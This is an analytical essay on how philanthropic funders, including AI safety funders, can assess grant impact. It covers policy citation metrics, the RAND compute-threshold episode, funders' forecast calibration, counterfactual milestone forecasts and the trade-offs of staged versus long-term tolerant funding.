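Britain provides the best data for checking whether policy citations reflect real influence. Researchers with public grants have to report any effect on policy, and universities submit "impact case studies" to a national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework. Expert panels grade these case studies, each of which describes in about four pages how a piece of research changed something outside academia. The case studies counted for 20% of the assessment in 2014 and 25% in 2021, according to *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (2024).

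Szomszor and Adie compared policy citations in Overton with researchers' own reports of policy influence for 67,702 projects. The correlation was 0.42, so citations accounted for about 18% of the variation in reported influence. Project size may explain some of the correlation, since larger projects have more papers to cite and more influence to report. The correlation was 0.58 in politics but 0.98 in mechanical engineering, which suggests that a few unusual projects drive some of the figures. Adie works for Overton, and its parent company paid for the study.

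Researchers' own reports of their effect on policy are also an unreliable standard. The review *The impact generated by publicly and charity-funded research in the United Kingdom* covers one survey in which 13% of respondents claimed one and another in which 73% did.

The expert grades are more independent, but the government publishes them only as totals for each university department. Szomszor and Adie therefore tested whether departments with more top-graded case studies also had more papers in the top 10% by citations in policy documents.

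| Subject | Correlation with top grades for impact |
|---|---|
| Economics | 0.52 |
| Education | 0.46 |
| Computer science | 0.27 |
| Law | 0.16 |
| Politics and international studies | 0.07 |

The results for law and politics, the subjects closest to AI governance, could easily be chance.

Bornmann, Haunschild and Adams (2018), in *Do altmetrics assess societal impact in a comparable way to case studies?*, used a different database, Altmetric. They compared 11,822 papers that universities had cited only in case studies with 120,784 that they had submitted only as examples of good research. After adjusting for field and year, they found that policy documents were clearly more likely to mention the papers from the case studies. But across universities, the correlation between policy mentions and grades for impact was close to zero or negative.

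These findings are compatible. Policy citations may help to separate research that someone used from research that nobody used, without showing much about how much difference it made. A relationship was also hard to detect in the second test, because universities submit their best stories, about three-quarters of the stories got one of the top two grades, and many have nothing to do with policy. Still, the same method could detect a relationship elsewhere, as it found a correlation of 0.57 between academic citations and grades for research quality.

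A funder could commission its own case studies instead. University College London spent about 15 person-years writing 300 of them, or two to three weeks each. At that rate, 40 grants would take about two person-years, so a funder would probably reserve case studies for its largest grants or a random sample.

### From a citation to an enforced rule

Citations are only the weakest of several traces that research can leave in policy.

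| Trace | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A citation | The writers knew of the work | Whether it affected what they wrote |
| Invited testimony | A committee wanted to hear from the group | Whether anyone changed their mind |
| Bill text taken from a publication | The group's words reached the drafters | Whether they would have written much the same without it |
| A provision that survives into law | Legislators accepted the rule | Who persuaded them, and whether anyone will enforce it |
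| Enforcement | The rule has consequences for companies | Whose work led to it, and whether it reduces risk |

Each step brings the work closer to the final outcome, but the evidence about who was responsible is often best in the middle, when a funder can compare a bill with a grantee's publication. An unusual definition that appears in both is strong evidence, whereas a common phrase such as "frontier model" is almost none. If the bill becomes law, the grantee's contribution matters more, but the funder learns little new about how large it was.

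Grantees often report only the early steps toward policy change. An adviser to wealthy donors describes a grantee that presented its 20 policy recommendations as a success. When pressed, the grantee said that only four had been even partly implemented. That could be an excellent result if the four were important and unlikely to happen otherwise, but it could also be a poor one, because a group can raise its success rate by recommending what a government already plans to do.

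In another case, an organisation reported that one of the people it had placed in government had written a memo to the National Security Council about a decision on AI safety. About a week before that report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite. The placement gave the organisation access to an important decision, and a funder who counted placements or memos would have recorded a success.

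### Tracing a training-compute threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. Several governments have used it to decide which models to regulate, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. The best-known American example was President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

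Six weeks earlier, Jeff Alstott of RAND, a research organisation, had presented *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) to a Senate subcommittee. In a letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), the committee's senior Republican, Ted Cruz, argued that the order captured all six recommendations in that testimony. He also cited Politico reporting that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for the section with the reporting rules. RAND's chief executive had acknowledged helping, though a spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. By Cruz's account, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for work on AI risk in 2023.

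This is much better evidence of influence than a citation, and a citation database would probably have missed it, because executive orders don't normally list the research behind them. But Cruz opposed the order and wanted to show that outsiders had written it, while RAND had good reason to play down its role. The match between the testimony and the order is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if RAND was already helping with the draft, its witness may have recommended things the White House had already decided to do.

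The order might well have included a threshold without RAND. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that various scholars, AI labs and governments had supported the idea, and the European Union put one in its AI Act. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, so the reporting rule lasted less than 15 months. If there was a 90% chance that the order would have contained the same rule anyway, RAND's expected contribution would be a tenth of that time, or about six weeks of reporting.

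The EU's threshold for training compute is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one. Clark (*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, 2024) put the cost of training a model at the two thresholds at very roughly $10 million and $100 million, and expected the lower one to cover far more companies than EU regulators had planned for. An adviser who persuaded officials to change one digit in the exponent could therefore have had a large effect without leaving any trace in the published text.

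The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some tasks in the June 2026 executive order resemble those in Biden's. But the new order uses classified tests to decide which models it covers, and its Federal Register text describes a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government early access to their models. A funder would have recorded Biden's order as a success in 2023 and its end as a reversal in early 2025. The funder might now claim partial credit for reviving the idea that the government should look at the most capable models before release, though that claim would be very hard to check.

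### Shared credit and the cost of claiming it

Several groups usually work on the same bill, and each can honestly report that it helped. Adding up their claims can count the same bill several times, as with the training programmes that helped the same researcher. A funder that supports several of the groups can avoid some of this double counting by first assessing the whole campaign, then asking what each group did that the others couldn't have done.

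The adviser who described the 20 recommendations has found it surprisingly effective to phone congressional staff and ask how influential a group was. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 25% chance that a grantee influenced a bill, and that staff name an influential group 60% of the time and any other group 20% of the time. If a staff member names the grantee, the probability rises to 50%, and a second, independent mention raises it to 75%.

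The answers may not be independent, since staff talk to one another and hear the same stories. Staff may also be polite about a group they like, or reluctant to admit that outsiders wrote their bill. It would help to ask who mattered before mentioning the grantee, and to include an office that opposed the bill. Staff are more likely to be frank if the funder promises not to publish what they say.

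Publicity can damage the work. Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, warns that groups can lose their most important relationships by claiming credit in public, because officials rarely want to look as if someone else made their decisions. In RAND's case, Cruz demanded the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised the government about it, and set a two-week deadline. Interest in such links can last for years. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) used government records to describe how a White House official had recruited a colleague from a think tank funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy.

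The article concedes that such ties don't prove the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. That is a fair defence against the charge of improper influence, but it also weakens the funder's claim to have changed policy, because the officials might have pushed for the same rules without the grant.

Grantees therefore have reason to be most discreet about their greatest successes, and a funder that relies on public claims will tend to favour groups with less to lose from making them. The funder can instead ask for a confidential account and check it with phone calls. But donors and outside critics then have to trust the funder's judgement, and secrecy about who shapes the law has drawbacks of its own in a democracy.

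Even perfect evidence of influence on a rule would leave it uncertain whether the rule does more good than harm. The law firm Cravath (2026) warns that compute thresholds may not last, because more efficient training lets developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. Cruz objected that Biden's order protected established AI companies. Others would say that a rough threshold was far better than no reporting.

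Suppose one funder values a reporting rule at 10 units of benefit and another at −5. If both think there is a 10% chance that the grantee brought it about, they value the grant at 1 and −0.5. If evidence from drafts and phone calls raises their estimate to 40%, the values become 4 and −2. Both funders now think the grantee is more likely to have brought about the rule, but their valuations of the grant are four times as far apart.

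## Funders' forecasts of grant milestones and how they turned out

Once a grant is over, it is hard to remember what anyone expected of it. A few funders have avoided this problem by writing down probabilities beforehand, usually for milestones, meaning checkable results due by a set date. Their records show how well grantmakers can predict the early signs, whether or not those signs predict the final outcome.

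### Open Philanthropy's predictions

The largest public record of such forecasts comes from Open Philanthropy. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) counts 2,850 predictions that the funder's staff had made by March 2022 across all its causes, from farm animal welfare to AI. A grant recommendation typically included three to eight predictions. One prediction was a 70% chance that a British grantee would have staff in at least two other European countries by the start of 2018.

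By March 2022, 1,345 of the predictions were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 of them true or false.

| Probability given | Predictions | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 44 | 11% |
| Over 10%, up to 20% | 42 | 24% |
| Over 20%, up to 40% | 133 | 33% |
| Over 40%, up to 60% | 251 | 53% |
| Over 60%, up to 80% | 224 | 67% |
| Over 80%, up to 90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

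The predictions were well calibrated except for events that staff thought were more than 90% likely. Only five of those eight events happened. Eight is a small sample, but if each event had really had a 95% chance, there would be less than a 1% chance of three or more not happening.

Calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. Since about half of all the predictions came true, someone who gave every milestone a 50% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the grants. The Brier score also takes into account how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. It is the average of

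(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the milestone is met and 0.49 if it isn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217.

Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a set of workshop slides, splits this score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217.

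To calculate the parts, you group the predictions by their stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its predictions that came true. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share that came true. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share and is highest when that share is half, as it nearly was here.

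The low resolution means that staff could predict which milestones grantees would meet only somewhat better than by guessing, and most of the uncertainty remained. Sorting the milestones into two equal piles would give the same resolution if grantees met about 69% of those in one pile and 31% of those in the other.

One reason may be that staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the organisation's internal guide to forecasting, suspects that people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, while better resolution takes research. Staff may also have chosen to forecast whatever they were most unsure of. A third of the scored predictions had probabilities between 40% and 60%, which is reasonable for hard questions but can't add much resolution.

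For comparison, untrained forecasters in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21, and users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, averaged 0.150. They answered different questions and could update their forecasts, so the comparison is weak evidence of who was more skilled.

### Weaknesses in the record

Staff usually scored their own predictions, because they were the ones in touch with the grantees. Prieto warns that they may have picked easy events or resolved ambiguous cases in their own favour, perhaps without noticing. Some predictions were about the funder's own opinions, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant. A grantmaker who likes a group can make that come true whether or not the group has achieved anything.

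The 743 scored predictions may not be typical either. Another 602 were ready for scoring but had not been scored. Staff had put 115 of these aside, for instance because the wording was vague or checking would have taken too long. The remaining 487 were overdue, often because staff waited until a grant came up for renewal to score them.

Forecasts about distant events were about as accurate as forecasts about near ones, which seems encouraging for funders with long-term aims. But only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead, and staff may have made long-range predictions only when the answer seemed fairly easy to predict. These results don't show that staff could forecast the effects of AI safety grants. Accuracy also varied between causes, and a quarter of the focus areas scored no better than 0.25.

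Accuracy didn't seem to improve over time, although improving it was one of the reasons for making predictions. Some staff doubted the exercise was worthwhile, because the predictions had little connection to decisions. The Brier score gives every prediction the same weight, so a grantmaker who correctly predicts ten office openings but is wrong about the one result that mattered will still get a good score.

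Outside scorers would remove some of the bias, but Prieto writes that grant details are often confidential, that outsiders would need a lot of background from busy staff, and that demanding scorers could damage relations with grantees. A funder could reduce these problems by having outsiders check only a random sample.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, doesn't seem to have published newer totals, though it says its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants. The Forecasting Fund it closed in March 2026 mainly supported other people's forecasting work.

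### GiveWell's forecasts and reviews

GiveWell recommends grants mainly for health programmes in poor countries, where results are easier to count. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) analyses 198 forecasts with known results, out of 660 its researchers made between 2021 and 2023. Unlikely events happened slightly more often than the researchers expected, and likely ones slightly less often. For example, events with an average forecast of 17% happened 25% of the time. GiveWell planned to repeat the analysis every year, but it doesn't seem to have published later figures.

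GiveWell learned more from the forecasts it couldn't score on time. In January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would estimate a water programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By then, it had too little new data to update the estimate. It concluded that both its staff and its grantees are often too optimistic about timelines.

The water programme, run by the charity Evidence Action, puts chlorine dispensers near the places where people collect water. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a webinar about past grants, staff said that Evidence Action had installed about as many dispensers as planned, but that only about a third as many people were using them as GiveWell had estimated. The grant would have counted as a success under a milestone for installations, but GiveWell decided not to renew it.

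Evidence Action's routine monitoring hadn't revealed the problem. GiveWell became suspicious only when a separate study it had funded in Kenya found much lower chlorine use. Later checks traced most of the discrepancy to fieldworkers not following the written procedure, for instance in how they chose households or interpreted chlorine tests. Such errors compound, so four that each inflate measured usage by 30% would together nearly triple it. A funder that relies on grantees to report whether they met their milestones could be misled in the same way, even if no one lied.

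Since 2025, GiveWell has published detailed reviews that compare what it expected from a grant with what it now thinks happened. The first two are in *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), and the webinar covers the others in the table.

| Grant | Original estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: payments to parents who get their children vaccinated, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths prevented | 7,900 deaths prevented |
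| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A for young children, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths prevented | 450 deaths prevented |
| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers | About half of people use them | About a third as many do |
| Against Malaria Foundation: bed nets, Democratic Republic of Congo | Child deaths fall by about 25% | Close to the original estimate |

New Incentives did better than expected because it spent about $20 per child instead of $40. The vitamin A estimate fell mostly because new data showed that fewer Nigerian children were deficient and more would have received supplements without the campaigns. Helen Keller Intl could therefore have met every target for children reached and still prevented only a fifth as many deaths as GiveWell had expected.

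The later estimates also come from models, since nobody can count the deaths that a grant prevented. GiveWell corrected an error in its New Incentives review within two weeks of publishing it. The correction raised the estimated number of deaths prevented by GiveWell's $120 million in total funding from about 27,000 to about 45,000. GiveWell chose the first two grants it reviewed partly because they were large or important, so they may not be typical.

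Grants in Tanzania are closer to work on AI policy, because they paid for advice to a government. GiveWell gave $13 million between 2016 and 2022 to Results for Development, which helped the government keep clinics stocked with a drug for childhood pneumonia. The share of clinics with the drug rose from about 48% to 90%. But the government had wanted to increase supplies anyway and had asked for the help.

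To estimate what the grants added, GiveWell looked at medicines they didn't target, such as paracetamol and zinc. Stocks of these also rose, but more slowly. If they had risen by 25 percentage points, for example, GiveWell could credit the grants with 17 points of the pneumonia drug's 42-point rise. A funder of AI policy work could similarly check whether a regulator that adopted a grantee's proposals also adopted comparable proposals that nobody had paid to promote. The comparison is rough, since a government may have its own reasons for favouring one drug or proposal.

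### Milestones that would have been met anyway

A funder can also estimate beforehand how much a grant would add by forecasting the same milestone with and without the money. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* does this for 18 AI safety proposals that were open for funding in the summer of 2026. FutureSearch sells the AI forecaster that produced the probabilities, so publishing them also advertises its product.

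For each proposal, the AI system estimated the chance that, by the end of 2028, an outside party would publicly take an action that required significant commitment, based on the project's new work. This tests uptake, and the required action differed between proposals. For ControlAI, a campaign group, the test was whether 250 parliamentarians from outside the United States would be listed on its campaign statements. For the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, it was whether journalism it had supported would be cited at least twice in official government proceedings.

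The system made each forecast for three donation sizes: nothing, part of the amount requested and the full amount. The forecast for no donation allows for the possibility that other funders contribute. If a grant can help a project succeed but never cause it to fail, the forecasts also give the probability that a funded project's success depended on the grant. For ControlAI, this is (70 − 39)/70, or 44%.

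| Proposal | Amount requested | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation | Chance that a success depended on the donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 44% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 59% |
| Transluce | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 32% |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 6% |
| Tarbell Center | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 4% |

A funder who judged grants by whether they met their milestones would rank Tarbell first, although the money would hardly change its chances of meeting them. Tarbell already has a multimillion-dollar budget, and FutureSearch expects it to operate at a large scale whatever this donor does. The AI system gave a similar reason for Timaeus, which has merged into a larger organisation with its own funding. The GPAI Policy Lab, which is developing ways to prove how an AI model was trained, would probably fail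 even with full funding. But if it succeeded, it would more likely than not be because of the money.

The same problem affects the whole portfolio. Fully funding all 18 proposals would cost about $15.8 million and raise the expected number of successes from 5.9 to 8.5, an increase of 2.6. A funder that took credit for all 8.5 would claim more than three times as many successes as its grants were expected to add.

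These figures are very uncertain. FutureSearch gave the same questions on three of the proposals to another AI system, which put ControlAI's chance without a donation at 55% instead of 39%, and the GPAI Policy Lab's at 28% instead of 11%. The 17-point difference for the lab is larger than the 16 points that full funding was expected to add. The second system had accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters without question, but it had also found evidence in the lab's favour that FutureSearch's system had missed, including that the lab's chief executive sits on an EU scientific panel.

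FutureSearch says that its forecaster has beaten leading alternatives on thousands of other questions. That is some reason to trust the individual probabilities, but less reason to trust the differences between them. At the end of 2028, we will know whether ControlAI reached 250 names with the funding it received, but not whether it would have done so with a different amount. Checking the differences would require a larger set of similar proposals, with funding assigned by lottery.

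The outcomes also leave out much of what funders care about. Transluce makes tools for examining AI systems, and its forecast is low partly because labs often use such tools without naming them in public. FutureSearch excluded community spaces and most awareness-raising projects because they didn't suit its test. The table can't be used to rank the proposals by value, because the amounts and outcomes differ too much.

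### The dispute over written targets

The adviser to wealthy donors who phones congressional staff about grantees thinks most donors never find out whether their grants worked. The adviser proposes that, before the donor pays, the donor and grantee agree in writing on a few indicators and the grantee gives each one a probability. They would then score the indicators once a year, without dropping any that failed. The adviser's firm offers this kind of monitoring, so it would gain if more donors adopted the idea.

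One climate advocacy group agreed to such a plan in 2025. It estimated that it had a 60% chance of protecting tax credits for geothermal and nuclear power, and a 25% chance of saving a set of government loan subsidies. It could have promised 50 meetings with lawmakers instead, which the group could control but which would have been much less informative.

The probabilities help to expose overclaiming. Suppose a group's fundraisers tell a donor that a frontier lab will adopt its testing tool, while its engineers think the chance is 10%. If the group writes down 80%, its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.58. If it writes down 10%, its expected score is 0.09. The higher forecast makes the proposal more impressive but will probably worsen the group's forecasting record.

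The forecasts also show which targets are easy, which the Brier score alone does not. A group that correctly gives all its targets a 95% chance has an excellent expected score of about 0.05, but it may have promised only things it was going to do anyway. The adviser therefore asks whether a 95% target is ambitious enough. Some likely results are still valuable, such as reaching 10,000 people with a cheap treatment.

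Probabilities also help a hits-based funder interpret failure. A grantee that accurately gives each of eight independent targets a one-in-eight chance will miss all of them about a third of the time. Missing all eight would be alarming if the grantee had given each an 80% chance. A single grant has too few targets for a funder to distinguish bad luck from slightly inflated forecasts, so the funder would need to combine results from many grants.

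The proposal would be more useful if applicants gave two probabilities of meeting each target, one with the grant and one without it. They would have a reason to understate the probability without the grant, but the funder could check those estimates against the results of groups it turned down.

The main objection is the work involved. The adviser estimates that a plan takes a grantee about half a day. Someone with experience inside a grantee organisation replied that it usually takes longer, even for one funder, and is extremely time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. The adviser answered that the climate group could report on its plan in under ten minutes, because each item either passed or didn't. Both could be right, because choosing good indicators takes longer than reporting the results. If each funder's plan took three days, a small group with five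 funders would spend 15 working days on them.

Funders could share one set of indicators, and the adviser thinks it would be easier for funders to agree on this than for a grantee to ask for it. Sharing would save grantees time, but any flaw in the indicators would then affect all of a group's funding. Coefficient Giving has generally used a lighter approach, with staff phoning grantees about every six months to discuss progress and problems. These calls can cover things nobody thought to ask about in advance, but they don't leave a record that anyone can score.

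The other serious objection is that grants can produce important results nobody expected. In Tanzania, officials said one of the main benefits of the grants was help with forecasting demand for bed nets and HIV drugs. GiveWell hadn't anticipated this, so no target would have captured it. The government also changed during the grants, and GiveWell's Adam Salisbury now puts more weight on how well a grantee works with officials than on a detailed prediction of what those officials will do. A funder can partly meet this objection by asking each grantee for its most important unplanned result, although any grantee could find something flattering to report.

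Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications on the same scale as ARM Fund, but historically didn't make probabilistic forecasts of what grants would achieve, and had practical doubts about doing so. One manager had tried forecasting for the website LessWrong, and found that writing questions useful enough to judge the project's performance took at least 5 to 10 hours. For 40 grants, that would be 5 to 10 weeks of full-time work. Another manager was keen to try quick forecasts for perhaps half of the fund's grants.

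The quickest suggestion was to forecast whether the managers would still be very excited about a grant after one, two or ten years. This has the same weakness as predicting a renewal, because people can talk themselves into staying excited. A better version is to forecast whether a trusted outsider who knows the project will rate it at least 7 out of 10. These ratings could capture unexpected successes that written targets don't cover, as long as the outsider doesn't know what the managers predicted.

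## Renewing grants when milestones are met

A funder that pays for a project in stages can stop after the first if the early results are poor, whereas one that pays for the whole project at the start can't get its money back. Paying in stages gives the funder an option in the financial sense, because it may make the second payment but doesn't have to. But early results are an imperfect guide, so some of the projects it stops funding would have succeeded.

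### What stopping early saves and loses

Suppose projects have two stages that cost 1 unit each. One project in ten is a hit, worth V provided the funder pays for both stages, and the rest are worth nothing. At the end of the first stage, 70% of the hits and 30% of the other projects meet the milestone.

Paying for both stages outright is worth 0.1V − 2 on average. If the funder pays for the second stage only when a project meets its milestone, it will pay for that stage 34% of the time (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3), for an average total cost of 1.34. The funder still pays for both stages of 70% of the hits, so staging is worth 0.07V − 1.34 on average.

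Staging therefore saves 0.66 and loses 0.03V, which makes it the better choice only when V is below 22.

| Value of a hit (V) | Both stages outright | Second stage only if the milestone is met |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.50 | −0.29 |
| 21 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 3.00 | 2.16 |
| 200 | 18.00 | 12.66 |

When V is below about 19, the project isn't worth funding either way, so staging is the best choice only when V is between about 19 and 22.

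If impact is heavy-tailed, a funder can easily underestimate V, the average value of a hit. Suppose one hit in 50 is worth 500 and the rest are worth 21 each. The average is then 30.6, and paying outright is worth 1.06, compared with 0.80 for staging. But a funder that has made 200 of these grants will have seen only about 20 hits, and there is a two-in-three chance that none of them was worth 500. In that case, the funder would estimate V at 21, which would make staging look slightly better.

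The biggest hits may also be less likely to meet an early milestone, much as highly novel papers tend to be cited late. If only 40% of the hits worth 500 meet the milestone, the value of staging falls from 0.80 to 0.50.

An easier milestone makes staging more suitable for large hits. If 90% of hits and 60% of other projects can meet it, staging is worth 0.09V − 1.63. That is better than staging with the original, stricter milestone when V is above 14.5, and better than paying outright when V is below 37. A funder looking for large hits should therefore use milestones mainly to stop projects that have clearly failed. A cheaper first stage also makes staging worthwhile for larger hits. If the stages cost 0.5 and 1.5, staging with the original milestone saves 0.99 instead of 0.66, and is better than paying outright when V is below 33.

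All this assumes that a unit of saved money is worth 1. A funder with a fixed budget and plenty of similar projects should instead compare value per unit spent. That is 0.052V for staging and 0.05V for paying outright, so staging is slightly better however large the hits are. The right comparison depends on whether money or good projects are scarcer. AI safety funders expect to give far more in 2026 than in 2025, which suggests that good projects are becoming the main limit, at least for the largest funders.

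Stopping early can also prevent harm. Suppose another 6% of projects would do harm of size V if they finished, and reviewers stop half of them after the first stage. Staging then prevents 0.03V of harm, which cancels the 0.03V it loses in hits. Because staging also saves money, it is the better choice at any V. But reviewers have to look for harm, because checking whether a group produced its three papers would not reveal any.

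### How milestones change what grantees attempt

The discussion so far has assumed that groups propose the same projects whether or not the funder pays in stages. But a group that knows it must meet a milestone may propose a less risky project.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes the economist Gustavo Manso's model of this problem, in which a researcher can either refine a method that already works or explore an untested one, which will probably fail but could turn out much better. Rewarding early results favours refinement. The best way to motivate exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. Both are necessary, because a researcher who faces no penalty for early failure and no reward for later success has little reason to work hard. Prompt feedback also helps, since it saves researchers from spending years on a bad idea.

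The model also implies that a funder best motivates exploration by committing to continue after poor early results, even if stopping would by then be the sensible choice. With staged funding, a researcher who knows the funder can stop may never start the risky project.

Suppose a group can choose between the bold project in the earlier example and a safer one, which has a 90% chance of meeting the milestone but only a 1% chance of becoming a hit. The group values renewal at 1 and a hit at R. If the funder stages its payments, the safe project is worth 0.9 + 0.01R to the group and the bold one 0.34 + 0.07R (assuming a safe project that would become a hit always meets the milestone). The group will choose the bold project only if it values a hit more than nine times as much as renewal. If the funder guarantees both stages, the group will choose the bold project for any positive R.

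The funder's loss can be much larger than the 0.03V in the first calculation. At V = 22, staging is worth 0.20 if the group chooses the bold project, but 0.01 × 22 − 1.9, or −1.68, if the group switches to the safe one.

Even a group that cares far more about achieving a major success than about its next grant may choose the low-risk project, because it can't achieve that success if it loses its funding and closes.

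### Risky research and NIH renewals

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines whether NIH is less likely to renew grants for risky research. It covers 103,164 grant cycles from 1980 to 2015. A cycle is one period of funding, after which the researcher can compete for another. NIH renewed about 45% of these cycles. The study measures risk in four ways, using the papers that each cycle produced.

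| Sign of risk | Renewal rate in the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|
| A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Later papers cite the work but not the research it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| The topics are new for the researcher | 6.9 points lower |
| The topics differ from those of similar grantees | 4.0 points lower |

These gaps remain after adjusting for the researcher's age and record, the institution, the review panel and other factors. Novelty had the opposite effect. Researchers who used recently introduced combinations of topics were more likely to get a renewal. Reviewers may welcome a new idea if it looks likely to work.

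Researchers who changed topic were less likely to have their grants renewed, and the gap was about as large for those whose original proposal had already described a change. In those cases, reviewers had approved the new direction and the researchers had followed it. A funder that encourages bold proposals but judges renewals in the usual way could have the same problem.

The study can't show that taking risks caused the lower renewal rates. A wide gap in citations may come from ambitious research or from careless work, and a researcher may change topic because the old one was going badly. Reviewers could have seen signs of these problems that aren't in the data. *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding* (Azoulay, 2023) adds that the data can't distinguish researchers who were denied renewal from those who never applied. But NIH renewed 35.9% of the grants in the sample, close to the 34.5%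 of renewal applications it approved in 2015, so most grantees probably applied.

The size of the gaps also depends on the analysis. In the 2023 account, the gap was 7.7 points for researchers who changed topic and 6.1 for those whose topics differed from their peers'. Adjusting for the number and quality of papers makes some of the gaps smaller, but it isn't clear that one should, since taking risks may affect how much someone publishes.

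In the revised abstract of their paper, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk taking as a choice made in advance, and still report lower renewal rates on all four measures. The new definition doesn't remove the main weakness, because researchers can observe extreme citation outcomes only after the work is done. Azoulay and Greenblatt now say only that the penalty "tends to be" sharper for novel research, which fits the February 2025 results, where the difference was clear for just two of the four measures. They still report a larger penalty for new researchers.

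Renewing risky projects less often might be right if they were worse on average. To test this, Azoulay and Greenblatt compared grants that NIH renewed, and found that patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often. This suggests that risky projects had to meet a higher standard, although one of the four measures gave the opposite result after adjusting for earlier productivity. However, if risky projects vary more in value, the renewed ones will be better on average even when every project faces the same standard.

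*NIH Peer Review* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012) describes how Mario Capecchi applied to NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised dropping the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all the money into the third, had strong results within four years, and later shared a Nobel Prize for work that grew out of it. If NIH had tied the money to milestones for the other two projects, he would probably have missed those milestones.

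More commonly, applicants get around the problem by seeking funding for work they have nearly finished. NIH reviewers give so much weight to preliminary results that applicants have often completed two of their three aims before they apply, and can then use the new grant to start the next project. Established laboratories can do this indefinitely, but new researchers have no earlier grant to pay for the preliminary work. An AI safety group could likewise meet every milestone by promising papers it has already drafted, and the funder would learn almost nothing from its record.

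### Long, tolerant funding at Howard Hughes

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds biomedical researchers in roughly the way Manso's theory recommends. It supports people instead of specific projects, usually for at least two five-year terms, and lets them change direction. At a review, researchers submit only their five most notable papers and a short plan. Those who lose their appointment still get two years of funding while they look for other sources.

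In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 researchers whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who depended on other funders, especially NIH. Dropping people without a good match left 69 HHMI researchers and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI researchers, then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

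HHMI funding was associated with 39% more papers overall, 55% more among the most cited 5%, and 97% more among the most cited 1%. The researchers also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least successful paper from before the appointment. We would expect both more successes and more failures if they were taking more risks.

The two groups' output was almost the same for the first three years and began to diverge only after four or five. A funder that reviewed HHMI's approach after a two- or three-year grant would have concluded that it made no difference.

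HHMI eventually holds its researchers to account. It ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. Publishing more papers, or better ones, made renewal significantly more likely only at the second review.

The results may exaggerate the effect of tolerant funding. HHMI chose people whose careers were already taking off, and some might have done equally well without its support. They also had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. Since HHMI combines long terms with freedom, good feedback and prestige, the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating early failure. The blog Nintil says the effect is so large that it may be too good to be true, and questions how far a programme for a narrow elite could expand. Azoulay and colleagues also say it is unclear how easily the programme could grow.

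Funders of AI risk research have a further reason for caution, because an approach that takes five years to show results may be too slow if the most dangerous systems arrive sooner. But committing to fund people while letting them change projects suits the field well, since the most useful project may be different next year.

### Active management at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, an agency of the US Department of Energy, funds risky energy technology. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), its programme directors review each project at least every quarter, visit the teams and suggest technical changes. The law requires milestones that determine whether a project continues, but the directors can change the milestones, budget and timetable.

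Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal data to study these decisions. Staff often changed projects, especially their timetables, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Limiting losses in this way may suit an agency that takes large risks when it chooses projects, but a hits-based funder would also want to give more money quickly to a project that was going unusually well.

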